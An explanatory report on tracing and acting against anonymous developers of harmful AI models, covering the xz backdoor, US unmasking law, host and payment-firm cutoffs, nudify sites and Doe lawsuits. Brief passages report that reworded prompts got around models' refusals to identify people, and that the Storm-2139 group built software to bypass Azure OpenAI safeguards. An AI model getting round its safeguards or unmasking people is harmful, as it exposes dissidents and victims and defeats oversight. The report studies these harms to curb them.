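No one has publicly identified the programmer known as Jia Tan, who began helping with xz Utils, a free compression tool used on most Linux systems, in October 2021. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) describes how other accounts complained that the tired volunteer in charge was too slow and urged him to share control. By the end of 2022, Jia Tan could change the code directly. In February 2024, Jia Tan added a backdoor that could have let an attacker run commands on affected computers. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, discovered it the following month after noticing that logins took about half a second longer than usual.

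The deception had lasted two years and five months when the backdoor was discovered, and Mastronardi wrote in *Half a Second* (July 2026) that the operator had never been identified. Many of the email addresses that pressed for Jia Tan's promotion appeared nowhere else, even in stolen data, whereas Khoroshev's old accounts left a long trail there.

Jia Tan left hundreds of timestamps. Colomar (2024), in *Analysis on who is Jia Tan, and who he could work for*, counted 676 code changes marked with the time zone that includes China and 14 marked with zones two or three hours ahead of UTC, and speculated that the person lived in China and worked for Israel. Another programmer pointed out that Lasse Collin, the original maintainer, had processed many of the 14 changes, so the unusual zones could be Collin's. Colomar accepted that this might explain some of them, but noted four other timestamps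 that must have come from Jia Tan's account. The mailing list's moderator added that all the time zones could be fake.

Faking working hours for two years is harder than faking a clock setting, but working hours can still have several explanations. The security company Kaspersky noted on its research site, Securelist, that Jia Tan submitted the malicious changes at unusual times. It suggested that the person might have been in a hurry, somebody else might have used the account, or a team might have shared it.

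The case also shows a risk of lasting pseudonyms. Jia Tan had a public record of useful work, which persuaded Collin to hand over control.

### How US courts unmask anonymous people

Private companies hold many of the records that would identify a developer. In the United States, someone with a legal claim can sue an unnamed defendant and ask the court to allow a subpoena, an order to hand over evidence. A model host might provide an email address and the IP addresses the developer logged in from. A second subpoena might then get the name of the customer assigned those addresses from the internet provider.

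Tracing a developer through company records can fail if the companies have deleted them, if the developer gave false details, or if the trail leads to a foreign company that ignores US courts. An internet address identifies a connection, which several people may share. In 2018, a federal appeals court held that being the registered subscriber of an internet address was not enough on its own to support a claim that someone had illegally shared a film.

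The US Constitution protects anonymous speech, so courts don't unmask a critic just because somebody has filed a lawsuit. Two state court decisions have been especially influential. In *Dendrite v. Doe* (2001), a software company wanted the name of a person who had criticised it on a Yahoo message board. A New Jersey appeals court said that a plaintiff must:

1. try to notify the anonymous person and give them time to object;
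2. identify the exact statements that broke the law;
3. make a valid legal claim;
4. produce evidence for each part of that claim.

If the plaintiff does all this, the judge weighs the strength of the case and the need for the name against the right to speak anonymously. Dendrite did not get the name, because it had not shown that the posts harmed it.

In *Doe v. Cahill* (2005), a town councilman in Delaware wanted to know who had insulted him on a local website. The state's Supreme Court kept the requirements for notice and evidence but dropped the final weighing. Under its test, plaintiffs need enough evidence to survive a motion for summary judgment, which lets a judge end a case that no reasonable jury could decide in their favour. They don't have to prove anything that depends on knowing who the speaker is, such as whether the speaker knew a statement was false. The councilman lost as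 well, because reasonable readers would have taken the posts as opinion.

The practical difference is that a plaintiff with good evidence may still lose under *Dendrite* if the name isn't necessary or if revealing it would do too much damage. Other states' courts and federal courts can choose either test, combine them or use another. They usually require less from the plaintiff when someone has copied music or films, because they give that activity little protection as speech.

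US courts often use one of two tests to decide whether to identify an anonymous speaker, but it is less clear what they should require from someone harmed by an anonymous model. They have treated computer source code as a form of speech, but a file of weights may not get the same protection. A person who appears in a fake nude image could probably meet either test, because the image is strong evidence of harm. A company that dislikes an anonymous report on its model's faults should find both tests much harder to meet. Both tests measure the strength of the claim, so passing one doesn't mean the name on the account belongs to the right person.

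### The cost of naming the wrong person

The methods that might find a malicious developer can also find a dissident or a whistleblower. Lermen and colleagues warn that governments could use them against activists and journalists, and they withheld their code for this reason. AI companies can train their models to refuse requests to identify people, but Zhang and Zhang found that a small change of wording often got around the refusal. Wen and Li gave their agents privacy instructions, which greatly reduced how often the agents named the right person. But in 37% of the answers that withheld a name, the agent had found it during its search.

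Trying to identify a developer can also harm innocent people. In 2014, *Newsweek* identified a retired Californian engineer, Dorian Nakamoto, as the creator of Bitcoin, partly because his birth name was Satoshi Nakamoto. Reporters surrounded his house, and he denied any involvement. An automated search could repeat this on a large scale. At 90% precision, a list of 1,000 suspected developers would wrongly include about 100 people.

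How much confidence investigators need depends on what they plan to do with a name. A weak match can justify a private check of further records, but not a public accusation. Governments can impose sanctions without a trial. The US Treasury's *United States Sanctions Senior Leader of the LockBit Ransomware Group* (2024) announced sanctions against Khoroshev on the day it named him. The indictment against him was still an accusation, whereas the Mirai authors pleaded guilty and were convicted.

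| Step | Confidence needed | Likely harm if the name is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Follow a private lead | A plausible reason to check further | Usually small, if the check stays private |
| Accuse someone publicly | Several independent links, no good innocent explanation, and a chance for the person to reply | Harassment and lasting damage to their reputation |
| Impose a sanction | "Reasonable grounds to suspect" in Britain, or "reason to believe" in the United States | Frozen assets, travel bans and a difficult appeal |
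| Convict someone | Proof beyond reasonable doubt, which the defence can challenge | Prison and a criminal record |

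## Acting through hosts, payment firms and app stores

An anonymous developer still needs other firms to store the model's files, carry its traffic and collect customers' payments. Those firms can often stop harm while investigators are still trying to identify the developer.

Many services depend on firms that their users never see. Civitai, a popular site for sharing image models, also lets people generate images. For a time, a company called OctoML generated those images on Amazon's servers, according to 404 Media's *Civitai and OctoML Introduce Radical New Measures to Stop Abuse*. OctoML or Amazon could have stopped the image generator, but only Civitai could have removed the models from its site.

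### What each kind of firm can do

The speeds below are rough and count from the moment a firm decides to act. Reaching that decision often takes much longer.

| Step | Speed | Usual legal basis | Reversible? | How easily the developer can get round it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model host delists a model | Minutes | Terms of service or a legal notice | Yes, if the host keeps the files | Easily, because anyone with a copy can upload it elsewhere |
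| Model host restricts access, for example by requiring a login | Minutes | Terms of service | Yes | Easily for skilled users, less so for casual ones |
| Web host or delivery network drops a site | Minutes to days | Contract or a court order | Yes, unless data is lost | Within days, if the operator has backups |
| Sign-in provider blocks its login button | Minutes | Contract | Yes | Easily, though existing users may have to register again |
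| Payment firm closes an account | Days | Contract and card-network rules | Yes, but often slowly | With more difficulty, through costlier processors or cryptocurrency |
| Advertising network rejects adverts | Minutes | Advertising policy | Yes | Easily, with new accounts and new wording |
| Search engine removes or demotes a site | Hours to days | Its own policy or a court order | Yes | With a new domain, which has to build up its ranking again |
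| App store removes an app | Minutes to hours | Developer agreement | Yes | With a new account or a disguised app |

Most of these steps are based on contracts, so a firm can take them without proving that anyone broke the law. Legislation covers some material directly. The US TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 requires platforms to remove intimate images published without consent, including AI-generated ones, within 48 hours of a valid request. The Act doesn't apply to the models that make such images.

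Before closing an account, a firm should save the files, login records and payment details. Otherwise, closing the account may stop the harm but destroy the best evidence of who was responsible.

### Why models are hard to moderate

Models are hard for moderators to judge because they are both content and tools, as Gorwa and Veale (2024) explain in *Moderating model marketplaces*. A photograph is easier because a moderator can look at it and decide whether it breaks the rules.

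A model can contain material that nobody sees until someone enters the right prompt. Researchers found that GPT-J, an open language model, had memorised at least 1% of its training data. A model can also produce material that wasn't in its training data, such as a real person's voice speaking new words. The host usually can't see the training data, and even if it could, it might not foresee what the model would produce.

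The same model can serve good and bad purposes. A host can judge it by what the developer intended, what people have done with it, or what they could do with it. The developer's description is the easiest evidence of intention to get, but a developer with bad intentions can leave them out of it. To learn about actual misuse, the host needs information from outside its own platform. Banning every model that people could misuse would remove almost every good image model.

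In June 2022, the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher uploaded GPT-4chan to Hugging Face, which had no content policy that covered models. He had trained the model on posts from 4chan's politics board and used it to publish more than 30,000 messages there. Three days later, Hugging Face's chief executive offered to leave the model up if Kilcher added warnings and switched off the features that let beginners run it with a click. Staff eventually blocked it completely. Kilcher had published under his own name, so the company could at least negotiate with him.

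GitHub's removal of DeepNude, a program that made fake nudes of women, didn't last. The creator withdrew the program in 2019 after a public outcry, but other people reconstructed the model and uploaded it to GitHub. GitHub removed those copies, yet Gorwa and Veale still found several imitations there in autumn 2023.

Civitai opened in late 2022 with almost no moderation. By 2023 its rules prohibited sexual images of real people, and human moderators checked new images from any model labelled as depicting a real person or a child. But the uploader chose the label, and someone making abusive images had a strong incentive to leave it off.

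### How the rules have changed

The rules have since become stricter. In 2024, GitHub banned projects designed to make non-consensual intimate images. By early 2025, Hugging Face prohibited content published without the explicit consent of the people it represented, and in May 2025 Civitai banned all models of real people. *Monet* (Wang, Xu and Lin, 2026) compared the policies of seven sites that host image models, including Civitai and Hugging Face, and found that all seven prohibited or restricted deepfakes of real people.

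Enforcement is much weaker. On those seven sites and an archive that publishes no content policy, Wang and colleagues found 23,947 models whose descriptions advertised a use that at least one site's rules prohibited or restricted. Civitai had 10,678 and Hugging Face 621. These figures count copies and versions separately. About three-quarters of the models were for sexual content, much of which is legal and involves no real person, so the total is a poor measure of serious harm.

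### Who made the deepfake models

The best count of deepfake models on Civitai predates the site's ban. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) found 34,439 models tagged "Celebrity" that users had uploaded by December 2024. People had downloaded them 14,908,183 times. Some of those depicted were barely public figures, and one had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. Of the 2,083 deepfake models from Civitai and Hugging Face studied more closely, 96% depicted women.

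Most came from LoRA fine-tuning, which could take as little as 15 minutes and needed only about 20 photographs and a good home computer.

The "Celebrity" models came from 2,804 accounts. The busiest uploaded 975 models, so banning it would have removed less than 3% of the total. Another 1,397 accounts uploaded one model each. The remaining 1,406 accounts uploaded 93% of the models, an average of about 23 each. A rule against repeat offenders could therefore have had a large effect, at least until the owners opened new accounts.

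Hawkins and colleagues did not generate any images, so they could not measure how many of the models were used to make pornography. About 14.5% of the models were tagged "sexy". Civitai's rules at the time prohibited sexual images of real people on the site but allowed models that could make them.

### What followed Civitai's ban

Payment firms influenced Civitai more than years of criticism had. Under pressure from them, the site banned several kinds of extreme sexual content on 23 April 2025. It also stopped people from earning money from AI models of real people and made those models harder to find, as 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers* reported. Wang and colleagues found that a large number of models appeared the next day on the archive that had no content policy.

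These changes didn't save Civitai's card payments. On 19 May, the site announced that it would lose them four days later, according to 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off*. LA Weekly reported that the processor was uncomfortable with AI-generated explicit material. On 22 May, Civitai said it would remove every model and image of a real person, including innocent ones. Its *Policy Update* (2025) called this "a requirement to continue conversations with specialist payment partners". Payment pressure may not have been the only cause, since Civitai also cited new laws in the United States and Europe, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*.

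Civitai gave uploaders a short time to retrieve their work. Users had already begun organising on Discord to save the models, and they uploaded more than 5,000 to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. That is about 15% of the number Hawkins and colleagues had counted five months earlier, and nobody knows how many others users kept privately.

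Civitai's competitor Tensor.Art also restricted pornographic and celebrity models after pressure from its own payment firms, 404 Media reported in *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms*. Some of the sharing may have moved to 4chan. *It Takes a Forum* (2026) found a brief rise in sharing there in July and August 2025, but the two-month delay makes the connection with Civitai uncertain.

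The archive had a longer-lasting effect. Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *From Celebrities to Anyone*, collected links to 1,451 sexual models shared on a 4chan board. Almost all led to a single archive, and the original hosts had deleted 63% of the models shared there at least once. The sample included only models that people were still sharing, so this figure doesn't measure what share of all deleted models survives. In the broader study by Wang and colleagues, about 12% of the models remained available through an archive after their original host had banned them.

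A host can block exact copies of a banned file by matching their hashes and catch many altered copies by comparing weights. But hosts would have to share files or measurements with one another, since a host can only compare an upload with models it already has data on.

Despite the copies, the ban probably made deepfake models harder for casual users to find. In May 2026, Wang and colleagues counted only 935 openly advertised models of real people across all eight sites. They searched by keyword and used stricter criteria than Hawkins and colleagues, so the fall from 34,439 does not measure the ban's effect.

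Civitai later wrote that improved moderation had helped it restore card payments through Stripe on a new service called Civitai Green. If that is right, the payment firms had given Civitai a lasting reason to enforce its rules.

### How much nudify services depend on large firms

Nudify services are a harder test because they exist to make the images that other sites prohibit. In 2025, the researcher Lakatos examined 85 such sites for Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception. Amazon or Cloudflare provided hosting or content delivery for 62 of them, and 53 let users sign in with a Google account.

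The following year, ISD's *Mapping the ‘Nudify’ Tools Ecosystem* (2026) identified 181 sites with a combined average of 40.1 million unique visitors a month. That total may count people more than once if they used several sites. Cloudflare served 104 of the sites and Vercel, another hosting company, served 28. Namecheap had registered the domains of 65.

There were also fewer independent operators than it seemed. ISD, a research group that studies online extremism and abuse, examined 28 of the busiest sites more closely and found at least 12 groups of domains that shared the same browser icon. Matching email addresses and servers linked other domains. An operator that lost one domain could therefore send its customers to another that was already running.

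If two companies cut off their customers in ISD's sample, nearly three-quarters of the sites would be affected, but not necessarily three-quarters of the visitors. One site received over nine million of the 40.1 million visitors, so whether it was cut off would matter more than whether dozens of small sites were.

Payments are less concentrated than they appear. Many sites displayed the names or logos of PayPal, Stripe, Square or the card companies, but ISD did not check whether those firms handled their payments. On the sites it investigated closely, card payments often went through an intermediary that converted the money to cryptocurrency. The customer saw an ordinary card form, and the card company might not have known what the customer was buying. One site with more than a million visitors a month recruited people to collect money through their personal accounts on services such as Venmo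 and Cash App. At least four sites accepted Telegram Stars, a currency that users buy through Apple or Google.

This suggests that operators are adapting to pressure from payment firms, although a single survey can't show how much their methods have changed. Cards still matter, because many customers would probably give up if they had to buy cryptocurrency themselves. The firms that convert card payments are therefore worth investigating too.

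How visitors reach the sites also indicates what a cutoff might achieve. Just over half of all visits to the ten most popular sites were direct, meaning that people typed the address or used a bookmark. About 25% came from search engines, 16% from links on other websites, 4% from social media and 3% from display adverts. Removing the sites from search results would do little to stop existing customers, but it could reduce the number of new ones, who first have to find the sites.

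### Pressure so far

Piecemeal action has not reduced traffic to nudify sites much. Indicator (2025) found that ten leading sites received more than 10 million visits in October 2025, 4% more than six months earlier. ClothOff's main domain had 1.98 million visits, over twice its monthly average from December 2024 to May 2025. Five of the ten sites still used Cloudflare, and six still let people sign in through Google. Meta had run at least 9,156 adverts for nudify tools since 10 September, despite its ban on them.

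These studies measured how much the sites depended on large firms while most of those firms still served them. They didn't measure the effect of a coordinated, sustained cutoff by hosts, domain registrars, payment firms and search engines, which nobody appears to have tried.

Persistence would matter because a site's time offline depends on how often it loses a supplier. Suppose a site needs two days to recover from each loss. If it loses a supplier once a month, it is offline about 7% of the time. If it loses one every week, that rises to 29%, and customers have good reason to stop paying in advance. ISD expects operators to move quickly, so recovery could take less than two days, especially for those that already have spare domains.

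App stores have tried harder to keep out nudify apps in 2026, with mixed results. ISD easily found these apps in Apple's and Google's stores in March, but the same searches no longer found them in June. Tate (2026) reported in *Apple and Google ordered by San Francisco attorney to take action* that in July San Francisco's city attorney sent both companies cease-and-desist letters about 13 apps. Apple then removed several apps, according to Pal (2026) in *Apple is finally removing AI apps that can digitally undress anyone*.

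In October, researchers using test accounts for a 13-year-old boy found 135 apps that could make sexual fakes. Tech Transparency Project's *How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids* (2026) also found that apps kept working on the test phones after Apple and Google had removed them from the stores. An app store can stop new downloads, but stopping existing users may require action by the app's web host.

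Some developers disguise what their apps do. Tsai (2026), in *Nudification Guidelines and Terminating Developer Accounts*, quotes a WIRED investigation of more than 400 connected apps and domains that posed as ordinary services such as language tutors and fitness coaches. When someone installed an app, it contacted a server that controlled whether they saw the innocent version or the explicit one. Users seemed to get the explicit version if, for example, they arrived through one of the network's adverts on Meta's platforms. Apple removed 19 of the apps and, in November, published stricter guidelines, according to AppleInsider's *Hundreds of AI apps were part of a network* (2026).

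Tsai notes that Apple's guidelines already prohibited such apps and argues that its review process can't catch this trick. A reviewer who installs the app in the usual way may never see the explicit version. Apple could have reviewers follow the adverts as customers do and test apps again after approval. This would cost more, but it would address the method of deception.

### Whether users stop or move

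The closest thing to a real test of a cutoff is the shutdown of MrDeepfakes, the largest website for sharing sexual deepfakes, which had more than 650,000 users. In early May 2025, a supplier the site did not name stopped serving it. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026) quotes the site's farewell message, which also gave data loss as a reason it could not continue. The supplier's decision therefore ended the site, perhaps because the operators lacked a usable backup.

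Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, studied what happened next on 4chan and two other forums. They wanted to compare the number of posts about sexual deepfakes with the number there would have been if MrDeepfakes had stayed open and the House of Representatives had not passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act a week earlier. To estimate the second number, they combined other pornographic sections of the same forum in whatever proportions best matched the deepfake section's earlier activity:

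gapₜ = Yₜ − Σ wⱼXⱼₜ

Yₜ is the number of posts in the deepfake section in week t, Xⱼₜ is the number in comparison section j, and the weights wⱼ add up to 1. A positive gap means more deepfake posts than expected.

| Forum section | Average gap in posts per week | Chance of so large a break (p-value) |
|---|---|---|
| 4chan requests | +3,294 | 0.10 |
| Deepfake section of Website A | +737 | 0.04 |
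| AI-generated section of Website B | +103 | 0.02 |

To calculate the p-values, the researchers repeated the analysis on each comparison section as if it were the affected one. The 4chan result stood out from all nine others, but with only ten sections, the lowest possible p-value was 0.10. Two other sections of Website B showed no significant change.

Some MrDeepfakes users probably moved to these forums, but the increase looks too large for that to explain all of it. MrDeepfakes had 48,734 posts in about seven years, or roughly 134 a week, far fewer than the increase on Website A alone. Website A's activity had begun to rise in March, before either event. AI tools were also improving during this period, which could have increased deepfake posts faster than other pornography. The study can't separate the effects of the law from those of the shutdown.

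It is therefore good evidence that closing one major site did not reduce activity on these three, but weaker evidence that the closure caused the growth. It also provides little evidence about an operator like ClothOff, because a company selling a nudify service needs working servers and a way to take money, while a forum's users can gather elsewhere for free.

### Objections to acting through intermediaries

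Unelected payment firms can have more power than courts over what people publish. Few websites can do without card payments, so an entire industry may have to follow a processor's interpretation of its own rules. Fansly, a site where people sell adult content, effectively banned furries, a community interested in human-like animal characters, because processors classed some furry material as simulated bestiality. 404 Media's *Massive Creator Platform Fansly Bans Furries* notes that most furries condemn bestiality. Civitai's ban likewise covered respectful portraits and political satire as well as abuse.

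Governments can use the same power. In 2023, after a request, Hugging Face removed a model that made China's leader Xi Jinping sing, citing a licence condition against political use. Gorwa and Veale could not establish whether the request had official backing, but they point out that the songs would be legitimate satire in many countries.

Firms also make mistakes, which are especially hard for anonymous developers to correct. In October 2020, the American recording industry persuaded GitHub to remove youtube-dl, a program for downloading videos. GitHub later took legal advice, decided that the program did not break the law in question, and restored it. It also set up a $1 million fund to defend other developers. But developers who formally contest a copyright removal in the United States must give their name, so someone with a lawful reason to stay anonymous may prefer to accept a wrongful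 removal. A fairer process would let them appeal through the original account or by signing a message with the key they used for the release.

Removal can obstruct useful research too. In 2021, GitHub deleted code that demonstrated how to exploit flaws in Microsoft's Exchange email software. Criminals were already using those flaws, but security researchers normally publish such code after a patch is available so that others can test their defences. Many researchers were angry, partly because Microsoft owns GitHub. GitHub eventually adopted a narrower rule against using its servers to deliver malware during an attack. A model host could also take a narrower approach, stopping public downloads but keeping a copy for researchers whose identity it has checked.

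The hardest objection to answer is that strict hosts push people towards careless ones. Civitai said in early 2025 that it had blocked 400 attempts to upload models optimised for making child sexual abuse material. The operators of an archive without rules have no reason to do the same. This is a good argument against banning harmless material that a careful host could supervise, but it is much weaker when a site's whole purpose is abuse, because leaving the site alone protects nobody.

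Hosts can reduce some of these problems by requiring a login or pausing downloads while they check a doubtful complaint. They can also give the uploader an explanation and a chance to appeal before making a ban permanent.

### Protecting targets when copies remain

Once enough people have downloaded a model, no host can recall it. Those who could be harmed may still have time to protect themselves, as others did after hacking tools were leaked in 2017.

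The Shadow Brokers were an anonymous group that published tools apparently taken from the US National Security Agency. One of them, EternalBlue, exploited a flaw in Windows that let an attacker take over a computer through its network connection. Microsoft released a patch on 14 March 2017, a month before the group published EternalBlue on 14 April. On 12 May, the WannaCry ransomware began using EternalBlue to spread, and it soon infected more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. It disrupted roughly a third of England's NHS hospital trusts.

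Nobody has publicly established who the Shadow Brokers were, and copies of EternalBlue are still easy to find. Even so, Microsoft's patch protected people who installed it from that method of attack. Many organisations had not installed it in the 59 days between its release and WannaCry. Others were using old versions of Windows, such as XP, for which Microsoft released a public patch only after the attack had begun.

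If an anonymous model is very good at finding software flaws, testers can use it to look for them before attackers do and privately warn the companies that need to fix them. Hosts could give testers and companies more time by pausing downloads. The comparison with EternalBlue is imperfect because that tool relied on a flaw Microsoft already knew about, whereas a capable model could keep finding new ones. Defenders would have to keep searching, and hospitals and small businesses would need help installing the fixes.

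The celebrity models that Civitai banned are becoming less important to ordinary victims, because newer tools can make a sexual fake from a single photograph. Cui and colleagues found 24,105 sexual fakes on 4chan in 41 days and estimated that 55.8% depicted people who were not celebrities. Their software for recognising celebrities was right about 88% of the time, so the exact share is uncertain.

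Stopping the images from spreading can help these people. StopNCII, a free service run by a British charity, lets an adult create a hash of an intimate image on their own device. Participating platforms receive only the hash, which they can use to find and block matching uploads. The person needs a copy of the image, and each new fake needs its own hash. The service can't block images in private chats or on websites that don't cooperate. Schools and employers can do more good by telling people about these services before an incident, so that victims know where to go in the first hours, when fewer people have seen the image.

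## Suing, sanctioning or prosecuting an unnamed developer

Hosts and payment firms can cut off a service, but they can't make its developer compensate anyone, as a court can. In the United States, a civil case can start before anyone knows the defendant's name, but collecting compensation is much harder than filing the case. Governments that try sanctions or criminal charges face other problems.

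### Filing against a Doe

A Doe lawsuit is a civil suit against a defendant whose name the plaintiff doesn't yet know. The complaint calls the defendant "Doe 1", describes what that person did and explains which laws they broke. For example, a student could sue the unknown operator of the website that made a fake nude image of her, and add the operator's name later.

A plaintiff who doesn't know the developer's name would need subpoenas to find it, but federal rules normally bar both sides from demanding evidence until they have met to plan the case. Since the developer isn't there to meet, the plaintiff asks the judge for early discovery. Many courts follow a test from a 1999 ruling in California. The plaintiff has to show that the unnamed defendant, called Doe, is a real person or company within the court's power, that earlier attempts to find Doe failed, that the claim could survive a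 motion to dismiss, and that the subpoena will probably lead to a name. If the release counts as speech, the stricter unmasking tests in *Dendrite* and *Cahill* may apply too.

A slow search for the developer can ruin the case, because the deadline for suing usually keeps running until the plaintiff names the real defendant. Federal rules let plaintiffs correct a mistaken name after the deadline, but most federal appeals courts hold that not knowing the name isn't a mistake. California's state courts, by contrast, let a plaintiff who really didn't know the name sue a "Doe" before the deadline and substitute the real name afterwards.

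### Notifying someone nobody can find

A court can't normally rule against people who had no fair chance to learn of the case. The plaintiff therefore has to serve the defendant, which means delivering the court papers in a way the law accepts. According to the law firm Freshfields, the ways to serve a defendant abroad include methods set out in an international agreement and methods allowed by the other country's own law. These are hard to use when nobody knows which country the defendant lives in, so the plaintiff can ask the judge to approve another method, called "alternative service".

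Email is the usual alternative. Baker McKenzie's *Service of Process on a DAO* (2022) describes an earlier appeals court decision that allowed it for a business that people could contact only by email. Email is less certain to work in countries that have joined the Hague Service Convention, a treaty on delivering court papers abroad. China, for example, has objected to informal methods such as post, and US courts have disagreed about whether this rules out email. The dispute affects companies like the South Korean owner of the "Baby Shark" trademarks, which emailed court papers to China-based businesses it accused of counterfeiting, according to Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *Smart Study Co., LTD v. Shenzhenshixindajixieyouxiangongsi*. The treaty doesn't apply when the defendant's address is unknown, so a judge may have more freedom to allow email for a truly anonymous developer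 than for a named one in China.

If the only trace of the defendant is a cryptocurrency wallet, the plaintiff can send that wallet a token containing a link to the court papers. Morgan Lewis' *Court OKs CFTC's Service of Process Through Online Forum, Chat Box* (2022) notes that courts have allowed this. In 2022, a New York court let the cryptocurrency exchange LCX use such a token to notify the unknown hackers who had stolen about $8 million from it. But anyone can send a token to a public wallet address, and fraudsters often do, so a careful owner may never open the link.

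Email has a similar weakness. *Spam-Filtered Email Service Unwinds a $13M Default Judgment* (Goldman, 2026) describes a dispute over drain-cleaning tools in which the plaintiff lost its $13 million default judgment because its emailed notice had gone to spam. A plaintiff with several ways to reach an anonymous developer should use them all and save any evidence that the developer has read the message.

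### What a default judgment is worth

A plaintiff can ask for a default judgment against a defendant who received notice of the case but did not appear. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Default Judgment* (2023), from a cryptocurrency case, sets out the usual approach. The judge first checks that the court has power over the defendant, then generally treats the complaint's factual claims about liability as true and considers whether they amount to a breach of the law. The judge can't award more than the complaint asked for. Courts rarely enter a default judgment against a Doe about whom they know nothing, but they have often done so against sellers known only by the name of an online shop.

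A plaintiff who wins in court must still collect the money. Suppose a court awards an injured person $500,000, but there is only a 10% chance of ever finding assets, and those assets would cover a fifth of the award. The judgment is then worth $10,000 on average ($500,000 × 0.10 × 0.20), which may not cover the legal fees. Foreign courts decide for themselves whether to enforce an American judgment, and many refuse if the defendant never accepted the American court's authority.

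A judgment can still become valuable later. In New Jersey, for example, it lasts for 20 years. If a pseudonymous developer becomes well known during that time and opens an American bank account, the plaintiff can ask a court to seize the money in it.

Courts can sometimes freeze or transfer assets even when they can't reach the owner. In the LCX case, the court ordered a freeze on about $1.3 million of the stolen money, which the hackers had converted to USDC, a digital currency. The companies behind USDC can block any wallet that holds it. US trademark law also lets a company that can't find a domain name's owner sue the domain name itself, and the court can transfer the domain to the company.

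Prosecutors can also seize domains. Manhattan's district attorney, Alvin Bragg, announced in September 2026 that his office had seized 12 sites with sexual deepfakes of about 1,200 people, according to gen-ai.news' *New York Seizes 12 Celebrity Deepfake Websites* (2026). Seizing a domain stops visitors from reaching the site at that address, but it doesn't compensate the people depicted or delete copies of the images elsewhere.

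Plaintiffs can also use a judgment to press other firms to stop serving the developer. An injunction, a court order to do or stop doing something, binds the defendant and anyone who knowingly helps the defendant break it. The plaintiff can send it to the developer's domain registrar, web host and payment firms. A firm that has only supplied an ordinary service may argue that the order doesn't cover it, but many would rather drop one customer than go to court.

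### San Francisco's case against nudify sites

San Francisco has taken this approach further than any other US government body. In August 2024, its city attorney, David Chiu, sued the owners of 16 of the world's most-visited nudify sites. His office's *City Attorney sues most-visited websites that create nonconsensual deepfake pornography* (2024) called the lawsuit the first of its kind. According to The Decoder's *San Francisco sues websites over non-consensual AI-generated deepfake porn*, the sites received 200 million visits in the first half of that year, and their operators were based in California, New Mexico, Britain and Estonia.

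Unlike individual victims, the city didn't have to show which site had made a particular image. Chiu told Mantzarlis (2026), in *San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 22 AI nudifiers*, that victims find this almost impossible. The lawsuit relied partly on California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets some public lawyers seek penalties for illegal business practices without an injured client.

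The original complaint named some defendants and listed others as Doe defendants. Chiu's office then looked for the missing names through companies the sites depended on, including search and payment firms, according to ABC7 News' *SF shuts down 10 of the world's most-visited websites*. In March 2025, about seven months after filing, the office added the names of previously unknown owners to the complaint.

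The first judgment came on 30 May 2025. San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney shuts down 10 websites that create nonconsensual deepfake pornography* (2025) reports that Briver, a company the city accused of running two of the sites, agreed to pay $100,000 and never to operate such a site again. The Unfair Competition Law allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, so $100,000 equals the maximum penalty for 40 violations. If Briver's sites had received an average share of the 200 million visits, the penalty would be less than half a cent per visit.

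By February 2026, the city had sued the operators of 22 nudify sites. Chiu told Mantzarlis that his office had served eight defendants. Two of them, Briver and one individual, had settled, and the office expected default judgments against at least three companies. It was still trying to serve another individual. Eleven of the original sites had shut down, at least in California. No later judgment appears to be public.

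The closures are a better result than the penalties. Far more sites had closed than had settled, partly because some domain registrars and registries had agreed to help take sites down. The lawsuit gave those firms a credible reason to act against customers they might otherwise have kept. But these are closures "in California", and a site that blocks visitors from there can keep operating everywhere else.

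A defendant who fights the case may also raise constitutional objections. Daily Journal's *San Francisco secures $100K settlement, injunction in deepfake pornography case* (2025) reports that legal experts warned of free speech challenges. A settlement doesn't test those arguments, and a default judgment usually doesn't either, because no defendant appears in court to make them.

### The New Jersey suit against ClothOff

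Individual victims have a harder task. In October 2025, a 17-year-old from New Jersey sued ClothOff, the nudify service whose payments and websites Bellingcat had traced. According to the complaint, a classmate used ClothOff in 2023 to turn an Instagram photo of her at the beach into a fake nude.

She had already sued over the use of the service, partly to find out what had happened and which images were involved. Her lawyer, Shane Vogt, told Indicator that she had learned little from that suit. The claims involved child pornography laws, so people invoked their constitutional right not to incriminate themselves. A nudify service's user is often much easier to find than its operator, but may have good legal reasons to say nothing.

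The second lawsuit names a company registered in the British Virgin Islands and two siblings in Minsk, Belarus, whom The Guardian had linked to ClothOff. Its main problem is reaching the defendants, whereas a Doe suit must first identify them. Indicator expected that the defendants would be difficult to serve because of their location, and even harder to hold accountable. The company may be easier to serve than the siblings, because companies in the British Virgin Islands must have a local agent. But serving a company that holds no money there would mainly help the plaintiff get a default judgment.

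The girl and her family also want the court to have the site taken offline and its content erased, New Jersey 101.5 reports. That could help her more than damages she can't collect. If ClothOff appeared in court, her lawyers could demand its records. They allege that several other nudify services send their requests to ClothOff's system, so those records might identify more operators. ClothOff has said it blocks attempts to make images of minors or of people who haven't consented. No ruling on these claims appears to have been published.

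### How Microsoft's Doe suit led to names

Microsoft's case against a group it calls Storm-2139 shows what a well-equipped plaintiff can do. The group used stolen customer credentials to get into Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service, which gives businesses access to OpenAI's models. Its members wrote software to bypass the service's safeguards, and they sold access to others, who made harmful material, including sexual images of celebrities.

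Microsoft sued ten unnamed defendants, listed as Does, in a Virginia federal court in December 2024. The court let the company seize a website central to the operation, which disrupted the service and gave Microsoft more evidence. After the case became public in January 2025, members of the group argued online about who the Does were, and some emailed Microsoft's lawyers to blame one another.

In February 2025, Microsoft amended its complaint to name four people, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It had also identified two people in the United States but withheld their names to avoid interfering with possible criminal investigations.

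Microsoft went from suing ten Does to naming four people in about two months, compared with about seven in San Francisco. But Microsoft had login records, because it owned the service the group had broken into, and a large team of investigators, while a schoolgirl suing ClothOff has neither. The Storm-2139 defendants were also misusing a known company's models, and the case might have gone much more slowly if they had been running their own copy of an open-weight model on rented servers.

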